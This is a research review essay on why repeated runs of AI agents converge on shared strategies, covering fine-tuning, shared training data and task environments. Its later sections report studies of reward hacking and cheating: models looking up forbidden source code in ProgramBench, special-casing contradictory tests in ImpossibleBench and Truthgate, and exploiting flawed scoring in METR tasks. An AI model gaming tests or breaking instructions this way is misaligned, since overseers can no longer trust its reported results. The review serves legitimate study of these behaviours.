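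Dierking and colleagues, who present the least reassuring evidence, distinguish a narrow default from the loss of an ability. A model has a narrow default if, for example, it recommends recipes with meat unless it learns that the user is vegan. This causes little trouble as long as the model adapts to that information. If it keeps recommending meat even then, it has also lost steerability, the ability to take a different position on request.

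In one study, models were trained to favour one side of everyday choices that reflect cultural values, such as individual independence against loyalty to a group. Each question offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, as intended, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training. But as training continued, the models also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. RLHF and DPO had the same effect, which was stronger when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker.

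A model might fail to follow an instruction to adopt a point of view because it refuses or because it cannot tell which answer fits. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of two actions matched a described point of view, without asking them to adopt it. Most failures to follow an instruction came with a failure to recognise the matching answer, and refusal accounted for a smaller share. The models' ability to write an argument for the other side lasted longer than their ability to pick that side's answer from a list, but it also declined with enough training.

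They then trained the most affected copies of Llama 3.1 on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the knowledge hard to access but had not erased it. However, the recognition questions closely resembled the instructions in the steerability test, so the models may partly have learned how to handle such prompts. The training was also deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training mixes many goals.

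After recognition training, the models could take the other side when told to, but they still mostly chose the trained side when the prompt gave no preference. Repeated runs of an agent usually receive the same prompt with no preferred strategy, so they can all choose the same strategy even if the model would readily follow a different one on request.

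## Do repeated runs of one agent follow the same strategy?

Two runs of the same agent on a long task almost never take exactly the same steps, but they often choose the same strategy at the start and keep to it. A behavioural basin is different because it would also draw in runs that started with other strategies. Most of the evidence for basins comes from models whose input is almost entirely their own output, such as two copies of a chatbot in conversation.

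### Why exact paths rarely match

Even runs that usually agree at each step soon diverge. If two runs have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, only about 12% of pairs still match after 20 steps. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes measuring agreement at each step by comparing what an agent does across runs with identical histories.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns, and shows how small differences add up over a run. The earlier version gave about the same probability to the trained version's individual actions as to its own. But the two versions' probabilities for the trained version's whole successful runs differed by a factor whose logarithm was about 228, which is a factor of about 10^99 if the logarithm is natural.

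Runs can still share a strategy if only a few steps decide it. In the example with 90% agreement, 90% of pairs of runs will match if one step decides the strategy, and 73% will match if three steps do.

Runs can also separate and come back together. Suppose that at each step a pair with the same strategy has probability s of separating, and a pair with different strategies has probability r of reuniting. Over many steps, the share of pairs that match approaches

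r / (r + s)

because at that share as many pairs reunite as separate. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.3, it is 75%.

Another agent's runs might make the same first choice in 75% of pairs and never change it. You could not tell the two agents apart from their final strategies alone, but you could by starting pairs of runs on different strategies. After 20 steps, about 75% of the pairs would match if the agent's runs tend to converge, and none would match if its runs never change strategy. Only the agent whose runs converge has a basin that covers those starting points.

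### Short tasks with tools

Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks and found high agreement between tool sequences. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models. Ten runs of a task contained an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model.

The tasks account for much of this agreement. In one, the agent has to find Alice's address and email her, so it has little choice about the order. Four tasks were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. On these, tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the rest. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.54 on the vague tasks, while the five proprietary models stayed above 0.80. Those five seem to favor certain sequences even when the task doesn't require them, although four tasks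 is a small sample.

Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps to catch unusual runs. The 60% figure isn't evidence that early steps are especially unstable, because the runs were short, averaging about two tool calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones. If runs had a constant 10% chance of diverging at each of three steps, 70% of first divergences would fall in the first two.

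*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that require facts from more than one text. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its answer. In ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Llama's runs first differed at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

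Agreement between runs was a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where their ten runs used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where they used four or more. Yet 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where its runs largely agreed. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta's explanation is that an early mistake commits a run to the wrong path. Runs could also fail together by misreading the question in the same way.

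Mehta then ran the models on 50 programming tasks, 1,000 runs in all. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as before, although their average run lengths differed about eightfold. An agent's consistency may therefore be a fairly stable trait of its model. Neither test identifies the strategies that the runs shared.

### The same result by different routes

Longer investigations leave more room for runs to differ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, asked agents to work out the equations behind simulated systems, such as two competing populations. An agent buys experiments from a fixed budget, proposes equations, and receives the coefficients that best fit its data. It solves the system if its final equations accurately predict experiments it has not seen. Four agents investigated the same systems three times:

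| Agent | Systems | Solved in no run | In one run | In two runs | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 55 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A later run had the same outcome as the first 78% of the time for GPT and Claude, and 88% of the time for DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek and Gemini look more consistent largely because they failed on most systems in every run. If success did not depend on which system an agent investigated, outcomes would still have matched about half the time for GPT and Claude and two thirds of the time for DeepSeek and Gemini.

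Whether two runs had the same outcome is weak evidence of whether they used the same strategy. Across all nine agents that Ji and colleagues tested, 230 sets of equations passed. Of these, 224 had different terms from the true equations and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities, so two successful runs may have described the same system quite differently. The measurement noise also changed between runs, so the same approach could pass once and narrowly fail the next time.

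Agents did repeatedly try to predict uninformative measurements, although the instructions had warned that there might be some. On the systems that contained such measurements, 115 of 127 final models included an attempt to predict at least one. This count covers all nine agents, so the habit was not limited to one.

### Sixty rounds of pricing

Unlike these studies, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compares an agent's runs with people's, using a simple business decision. Three models each played 40 sellers with different ages, genders and fields of study. In each of 60 auctions, the seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item would not sell, and then learned the profit. Forty people had faced the same task.

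| Sellers | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |

People's prices varied two to three times as much as the models'. Feng and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and the price sequences from different runs had correlations above 0.99. Temperatures from 0 to 1 gave similar results, which suggests that the models put most of their probability on a few prices even at temperature 1.

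The models had not simply all found the best price. In these auctions, the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. Raising the reserve price can bring in more money from the winner, but it also risks losing the sale. The two effects balance at the price r where

r × f(r) = 1 − F(r)

Here F(r) is the chance that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f(r) is how fast that chance rises with r. The best price does not depend on the number of bidders. For the two distributions of bidders' values in the experiment, the best prices are about 42 and 63, both far above the models' average prices. But models and people earned nearly the same profits, so the results gave a seller little reason to change its prices.

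Feng and colleagues also gave models a person's first 30 rounds and told them to use these as a reference while choosing their own prices to maximise profit. In the last 30 rounds, the models' prices were closer to the person's than when they started without the record. The average gap was about 0.40, compared with 0.62 without the record, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The models' usual low, steady prices therefore look more like a default than a state to which runs return, although this is a mild test because the instructions drew attention to the person's record.

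### Ten-hour runs that keep their first plan

The most direct evidence about strategies comes from *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,338 much longer runs. In each run, an agent had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a benchmark. The runs covered seven benchmarks, four models to train and three frameworks (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions). The researchers defined a strategy by its training method, data source and sequence of training stages. Scripts and a language model labelled the strategies, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

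The initial training method was identifiable in 814 runs. The table also shows how often an agent changed any part of its strategy from one training attempt to the next.

| Framework | Most common first method | Runs that began with it | Later changes of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 166 of 231 (72%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | Fine-tuning through a small adapter | 274 of 306 (90%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
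| OpenCode | Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 184 of 277 (66%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

Two Codex CLI runs drawn at random would begin with the same method at least 80% of the time, since 0.895 squared is 0.80. The type of task does not explain the difference between frameworks. For every combination of benchmark and model to be trained, Claude Code was more likely than Codex CLI to fine-tune all the weights and less likely to use an adapter. However, both methods train a model to imitate examples, and labeling them as one method would increase the measured agreement within each framework and greatly reduce the difference between them.

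Each framework ran several models, so these counts are not strictly repeats of one agent. The framework's instructions might also account for some of the preference for a method. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and found stable patterns of behaviour attributable to the model after controlling for the task and the software around it. This makes it more plausible that the models contribute to the preference, although those patterns are broader than a choice of training method.

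Agents rarely changed strategy once they had started. Lim and colleagues found a new strategy in 74 of 3,557 transitions between training attempts (2.1%). This may be an undercount, because they often could not tell where the training data came from, but the source changed in only 38 of the 1,401 transitions (2.7%) where they could. Agents usually kept their strategy even when it was failing. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, scores stayed close to zero, yet Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6% of transitions, and the other frameworks did so less often.

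To find out why, Lim and colleagues ran new experiments with a single agent, Claude Code using the model Opus 4.6. They added a second copy of the model to review results and suggest improvements. In three representative runs, each on a different benchmark, the main agent adopted all 22 suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for switching to another. In the programming run, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning 11 times. The agent wrote scripts for it but never ran them, and instead launched 14 versions of supervised fine-tuning. In the competition mathematics run, the agent was already using reinforcement learning and ignored three suggestions to begin with fine-tuning.

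The agent therefore kept to whichever strategy it started with. A human reviewer could change that strategy before training began. On AIME 2025, the agent proposed fine-tuning, and the reviewer asked it to spend most of the budget on reinforcement learning. The agent did so competently, skipped fine-tuning altogether, and then kept making small adjustments to the new strategy without further gains. If it had strongly preferred fine-tuning, it would have gone back to it. It may have stayed with reinforcement learning partly because a person had approved the plan, but it looks much more like an agent that tends to make the same first choice and then persists with whatever it has started.

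Lim and colleagues copied one unfinished run from each of three benchmarks and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy. All the copies scored higher than the originals, by as much as 17.44 percentage points on grade-school mathematics. When the agent was only told to reconsider, with no alternative named, it kept its current strategy every time. The test shows that the agent could carry out a better strategy that it would not choose by itself, but it does not show that switching usually helps, because the researchers picked both the moment and the alternative.

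One hint that runs are pulled back towards supervised fine-tuning comes from the few that changed their training method. Among the original 1,338 runs, 16 are known to have done so, making 35 changes in total, and 15 of those changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning. A basin of attraction around fine-tuning would produce such returns, but so would an agent that tries an alternative, gets a poor score and goes back to what had worked.

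Higher-scoring runs do not necessarily follow more similar strategies. *ROAR* (2026) sorted runs from several AI research systems into ten groups by score on each of two packing problems, then measured how much the programs varied within each group. Variation did not tend to fall as scores rose on either problem (correlations of −0.06 and 0.08). With only ten groups per problem, the test could have missed a modest effect.

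### When a model reads its own output

The clearest candidates for basins come from loops in which a model's output becomes its next input. Ko and Geiping recount the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to exchanges of symbols with very few different words.

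One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's positive tone with a slightly stronger one. If the tone intensified by 10% at each turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. A bias that hardly shows in a single reply could then determine where a conversation ends up.

A share of 90% is strong evidence of a basin if the conversations started in many different ways, but if they all began with the same open-ended invitation, the invitation would explain some of the agreement. Starting points matter in at least one other model, DeepSeek-V3. Ko and Geiping cite work by Bricknell in which that model's conversations fell into several distinct groups, and the opening of a conversation helped predict its group.

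Ko and Geiping's own debates provide a broader test because they covered 20 topics. In these debates, each model drifted towards a different region. The pattern remained when the two copies of a model had neutral roles instead of arguing opposite sides, so the debate format did not cause it.

Their main measure of the separation between these regions is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own replies. Ko and Geiping note that every model scored above 1, but the score cannot fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identically distributed replies would score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4.08 indicates real separation, but four of the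 eight models scored between 1.5 and 1.84. For those four, the evidence of separation comes more from the plotted paths and the repeated debates than from the score.

The measurements also removed each topic's average before comparing replies. The similarity that developed between debates on different topics was therefore in their manner of talking, such as Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself, rather than in a strategy for solving a problem.

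According to Ko and Geiping, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to paraphrase their own last output and found that the text settled into a two-step cycle, in which the model turns version A into version B and then B back into A. This shows that each run becomes stable, but not that runs from different starting texts converge. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so a recipe and a news report should end in different cycles.

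The instruction can matter as much as the model. When Tacheny (2026) asked models to negate a text instead of paraphrasing it, prompt design strongly influenced whether the loop settled or kept exploring. Kaplanski found that even loops that settle need not converge. A long conversation may not escape collapse by itself either, since *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that variety in 1,000-round exchanges had levelled off by the second half.

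An agent is partly in a loop too, because it keeps rereading its own plans and notes. Test results and error messages interrupt the loop, but Lim and colleagues suggest that accumulating recent logs can keep the agent from reconsidering its plan. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, which try a few approaches early and then make long series of small edits to one that looks promising. Its remedy is to start new agents that have not seen the earlier work. This removes the accumulated notes, but it also brings back the model's usual first choice. A coordinating agent therefore writes a separate prompt for each new agent and can start it from a different earlier solution.

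## Could shared training data explain the convergence?

Every run of a model uses the same weights, which were trained on the same text. If most solutions to a certain kind of problem in that text use one strategy, a model that accurately reproduces the text's distribution will usually use that strategy too. Its runs will converge without any mode collapse, because its outputs are as varied as the distribution it learned from.

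Suppose 90% of the tutorials, forum answers and programs that deal with slow code use caching. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data would then choose caching in 90% of its runs. If only 40% of those sources use caching and the model still chooses it in 90% of runs, the training data explain why caching is the most common choice, but not why the model chooses it so often. Post-training or something else must have raised the rate from 40% to 90%.

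The relevant frequency is how often a strategy appears in the training data in situations like the one the model faces. For example, "the" is the most common word in English, but hardly anyone says it when asked to pick a word.

In West and Potts's random-number test, the base model already had a weak preference for 7, as people do, and post-training made it much stronger. The training data can explain why the model favoured 7, but how often it chose that number is mostly due to post-training.

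### What base models already prefer

Comparing a model with its base model should therefore show how much of a preference existed before post-training. This comparison is difficult because a base model's answers depend on the text that comes before them, so it has no single distribution of answers to a question.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, measured this with 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a digit or rolling a die. They wrote 100 openings for each task, some playful and some formal, and collected 2,000 answers to each opening. With one opening, a base model strongly favoured the digit 7, and with another it favoured 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave nearly the same distribution whatever the opening, and that distribution closely resembled one the base model had produced for some opening. Later training mostly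 moved more probability onto the numbers that were already common.

Samanta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selects one of the base model's existing distributions. But they picked the closest of 100 candidates, so some resemblance was guaranteed.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that adding a few words to the prompt can make a base model as repetitive as a chatbot. They asked three base models from different developers to complete metaphors on five topics. With a plain opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, each model used some comparisons clearly more often than others. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic and its share of 100 answers.

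| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

The agreement on doubt and language suggests that the three models learned these comparisons from similar text. The results for time fit this explanation less well, because two of the base models preferred a thief, while the newer post-trained models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested overwhelmingly said river. A base model can hold several strong associations, and later training affects which one users see.

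Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can create a favourite comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples and added a single metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the model's already preferred comparison, the comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used a comparison that had ranked sixth, that comparison reached only 1% to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model continued to compare time to a river.

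Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, so the conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong. Commercial fine-tuning uses far more data, so a phrase could easily occur that often.

### The One-Word Census

A second comparison is with models from other developers. Developers all train on large amounts of public text, so if that text leads models to an answer, models from different developers should tend to share it. If only one developer's models tend to give that answer, the cause is more likely to be something particular to that developer.

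*The One-Word Census* is the broadest comparison of this kind. For its third version, published in October 2026, Tapan Parikh gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Almost all the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and one asked for any word. Each model answered each prompt eight times in separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1, which produced about 78,000 usable answers.

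In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all answers from all models. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and the Sahara made up 99% of those for deserts. When the prompt asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Virtues were the most varied category, but honesty still made up 23% of the answers.

Eight answers per prompt also let Parikh separate two kinds of sameness. Conformity is agreement with other models. He scores each answer by its surprisal:

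surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is how many times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers. If 790 of 832 answers from other models were "oak" and there were 20 different answers, "oak" would score about 0.1 bits, and an answer that no other model gave would score about 9.7 bits. A low average means a model usually gives answers that are common among the other models.

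Self-consistency is agreement between a model's own runs. Parikh measures it by dividing the number of different answers by the number of runs, so eight identical answers score 12.5%, and a lower score means more consistency. Models with lower average surprisal are usually more self-consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average surprisal, 1.00 bits, and scored 15%, while Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30 bits, and scored 62%.

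A model can also give the same answer in every run without matching other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while most other models usually named cheddar. Public text that all developers share is a poor explanation for an answer specific to one model, but a much more plausible explanation for "oak".

### Human first answers as a reference

Parikh tested whether models repeat the most common words by comparing their top answer in each category with word frequencies in large collections of text. The top answer was the most common in text of the words models gave in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen among the same words in proportion to their frequency in text, the top answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of the actual 63%.

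This rules out simple copying of word frequencies, but not a training-data explanation. People's answers when asked to name a member of a category are a better guide than word frequencies, because a word like "potato" also appears in many recipes, where nobody has been asked to name a vegetable. Psychologists have collected such answers for 20 of the categories. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, while people's most common answer made up 36% of their first responses. For trees, only 31% of people said oak.

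Pooling repeated runs could exaggerate the gap, since each person answered only once. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people, but 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given.

The people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so their task did not exactly match the models'. The setting matters a lot for "Name a country", where two thirds of the students named the United States but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. Unlike the students, a chatbot has no home country, and asking it for a single word also discourages a two-word name.

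### Where the shared answer becomes dominant

Parikh then gave the same prompts to open models with published copies from different stages of training, and collected 20 answers per prompt. The table shows how often each copy gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
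| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, rose from 15% as a base model to 40% in its final form. Part of each rise comes from learning to answer the question at all, since a base model may continue the prompt without answering it.

To get around this, Parikh compared the probabilities that the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already gave the most popular answer the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. The ranking came from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly increased the favourite's lead. Because the list contained only answers popular among the 105 models, the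 comparison would have missed any other word that a base model rated as more probable.

"Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts, so its probability was likely below 1.5%. After fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and later training reduced it to 2%. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, some of which show a made-up tool returning random words. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a proven cause, but we would expect this pattern if post-training data had created the preference.

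### Shared mistakes

Models may agree on an answer because it is correct, whatever text they were trained on. Researchers can partly control for this by looking only at questions both models get wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

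After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more. The Helm estimates imply that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, good models will also be marked wrong together for choosing the correct one. Both effects could raise agreement without any shared training text.

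Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on ten-option questions would match on about 64% of them by chance. If they actually matched on 75%, their similarity would be about 0.30. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not only their final choices.

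Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that both pretraining and post-training contribute to it.

### Matching an unseen partner

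Agreement can also be deliberate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York should meet. Any place would do if both chose it, so each looks for a focal point, a place that stands out to the other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that focal points usually depend on a shared background that gives the options meaning.

Two runs can therefore agree because each predicted the other's choice, or because both had the same first choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities using 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier given to people. One instruction was simply to pick an answer, another to guess what a partner would pick, and a third to try to match the partner.

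When simply told to pick, with no reason to match, models agreed with one another more than people did. Their advantage shrank under the other two instructions, and people clearly did better on one of the two sets of questions. More reasoning did not help the models. After long deliberation, one model often chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from initially favoring the same options.

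*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an online post, describes a similar game in which models from five developers earned a point for each of the other models they matched. The post reports that GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible four over 75 prompts. Without a version in which the models had no reason to match, the score doesn't show whether the matches came from reasoning or habit.

Games that reward different choices are more revealing, because a shared habit lowers the score. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had each of 13 models play single rounds with a copy of itself, and told it that its partner was the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 as the game-theory baseline. Several small open models did well when they had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ.

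Two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both. Copies with exactly the same information can do no better than choose at random when they try to differ, which would not beat the baseline. The two models probably used their roles as player 1 and player 2 to divide up the options. Ordinary runs of an agent have no such roles and usually have no information about one another, so a shared first choice is the simpler explanation for their agreement.

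### Why agreement between developers is weak evidence

Models from many developers may share a first choice because the developers use similar post-training methods, not because the models learned from the same public text. The census shows that post-training can change many first choices. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 of 96 categories.

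Models also learn from one another's outputs. DeepSeek trained v3-0324 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and chatbot text on the web can enter any developer's pretraining data. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection. Excluding pairs of models from the same developer, as Goel and colleagues did, does not remove links between developers. Recent base models may also have trained on chatbot text, so those trained before chatbots became common better reflect human writing.

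Disagreement between developers' models is more informative than agreement. If one model usually chooses a strategy that other developers' models rarely choose, widely shared text is unlikely to be the reason. In Lim and colleagues' ten-hour runs, shared training text could explain why agents in both Claude Code and Codex CLI usually began with fine-tuning on examples, but not why the two groups preferred different versions of it.

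## Could the task and its environment explain it?

Repeated runs of an agent share the same task as well as the same weights. If only one approach to the task works, every successful run has to use it, regardless of the model's tendencies. The runs would then converge even without mode collapse or a common habit in the training data.

### Simon's ant

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and leaves an irregular path that is hard to describe. It may still follow a few simple rules, such as going around anything it can't climb. Simon argues that the path's complexity comes from the surface of the beach, and that another small creature with a home in the same place might take a very similar path.

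A hundred ants would all take this route because of the shape of the beach, though someone watching might think that ants are born preferring it. If the beach were raked flat, they would walk more or less straight home.

An affordance is an action that the environment makes possible for the agent. A narrow gap between two stones lets an ant through but not a dog. An AI agent's affordances include calling its tools and changing the files and visiting the websites it can access. They also depend on its abilities. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether models would take unintended shortcuts in eight settings. In some of the more complicated settings, models without reasoning training had trouble getting far enough to take the shortcut.

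Simon also proposed treating a person's memory as part of the environment. For a language model, this would count everything learned in training as part of the environment, so the environment would explain every choice. Here, "environment" means only what lies outside the weights: the task, instructions, tools and feedback.

### How an environment produces agreement

Sometimes only one option works. If a company keeps its records in a database that accepts a single query language, every run that retrieves them uses that language.

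In other cases several options work, but one takes much less work. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When models had internet access, automated judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, although the instructions forbade it. In the vast majority of violations, the model looked up the source code, which is far easier than writing a new version. The rates are uncertain because the nine judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

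Obstacles can also remove options one by one. Suppose a task seems to offer ten approaches but only one works, and each run tries them in a random order until it finds the one that does. The first choices are spread evenly, so two runs match 10% of the time and the effective number of strategies is 10. Runs need 5.5 attempts on average, and all finish with the same approach. Anyone who recorded only the final strategies would see perfect agreement, even though the model had no preference.

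This depends on the runs being persistent. If a run moves on to a new option after each failure with probability c, and otherwise gives up, the share of runs that reach the working option is

(1 + c + c² + … + c⁹) / 10

| Chance of trying another option after a failure | Runs that reach the working option |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 96% |

Now suppose that two of the ten options work. The model chooses one of them, A, first in 4% of runs and the other, B, first in 1%. After each failure, it chooses among the remaining options in the same proportions as before, so 80% of persistent runs reach A before B and end with it. The obstacles rule out the eight options that made up 95% of first choices, so the final strategy depends on the model's preference between A and B, which was hardly visible in its first choices. The effective number of final strategies is about 1.5, although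 the environment allowed two.

### The same model on different tasks

Researchers can measure how much the environment matters by keeping the model fixed and changing the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the existing tests for programming tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. They told agents to follow the descriptions. An agent can pass only by breaking that instruction, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate.

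When a single expected result was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of 349 tasks based on repairs to real software, but on only 2.9% of 103 self-contained programming problems. The agent had a full set of tools for the repairs and none for the programming problems, which may explain part of the gap.

In a cleaner comparison from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 impossible problems when one test was wrong, and none of the same 90 when two tests contradicted each other. A single special case in the code can satisfy one wrong test, but not two tests that require different results for the same input. The contradiction therefore made cheating harder but not impossible, since GPT-5 had cheated on 92% of such problems in ImpossibleBench under looser instructions.

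These rates are calculated across different tasks, so they don't measure how often repeated runs of one task match. If GPT-5 had a 76% chance of cheating on each repair task, two runs of the same task would match on whether they cheated about 64% of the time. If it always cheated on 76% of the tasks and never on the rest, they would always match.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported how often agents cheated on individual tasks. One task asked the agent to speed up a training program while keeping its result nearly the same, and the scoring left an obvious shortcut. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an online post that picked this task as the most exploitable of its set, METR found cheating in almost 100% of runs. The runs converged on this strategy in large part because the scoring was flawed.

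Harder tasks do not always lead to more cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a benchmark by Thaman in which models that behaved properly on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The results are compatible if cheating depends on how hard it is compared with solving the task honestly. Making an honest solution harder makes a shortcut more attractive. But no honest solution can pass in ImpossibleBench, so a more difficult task may only make it harder to understand the program well enough to cheat.

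### Changing the instructions or the access

Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions around the same tasks. The table shows cheating rates on the versions with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | 103 short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | 349 software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 349 software repairs | 54% | 9% |
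| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | 349 software repairs | 49% | 12% |
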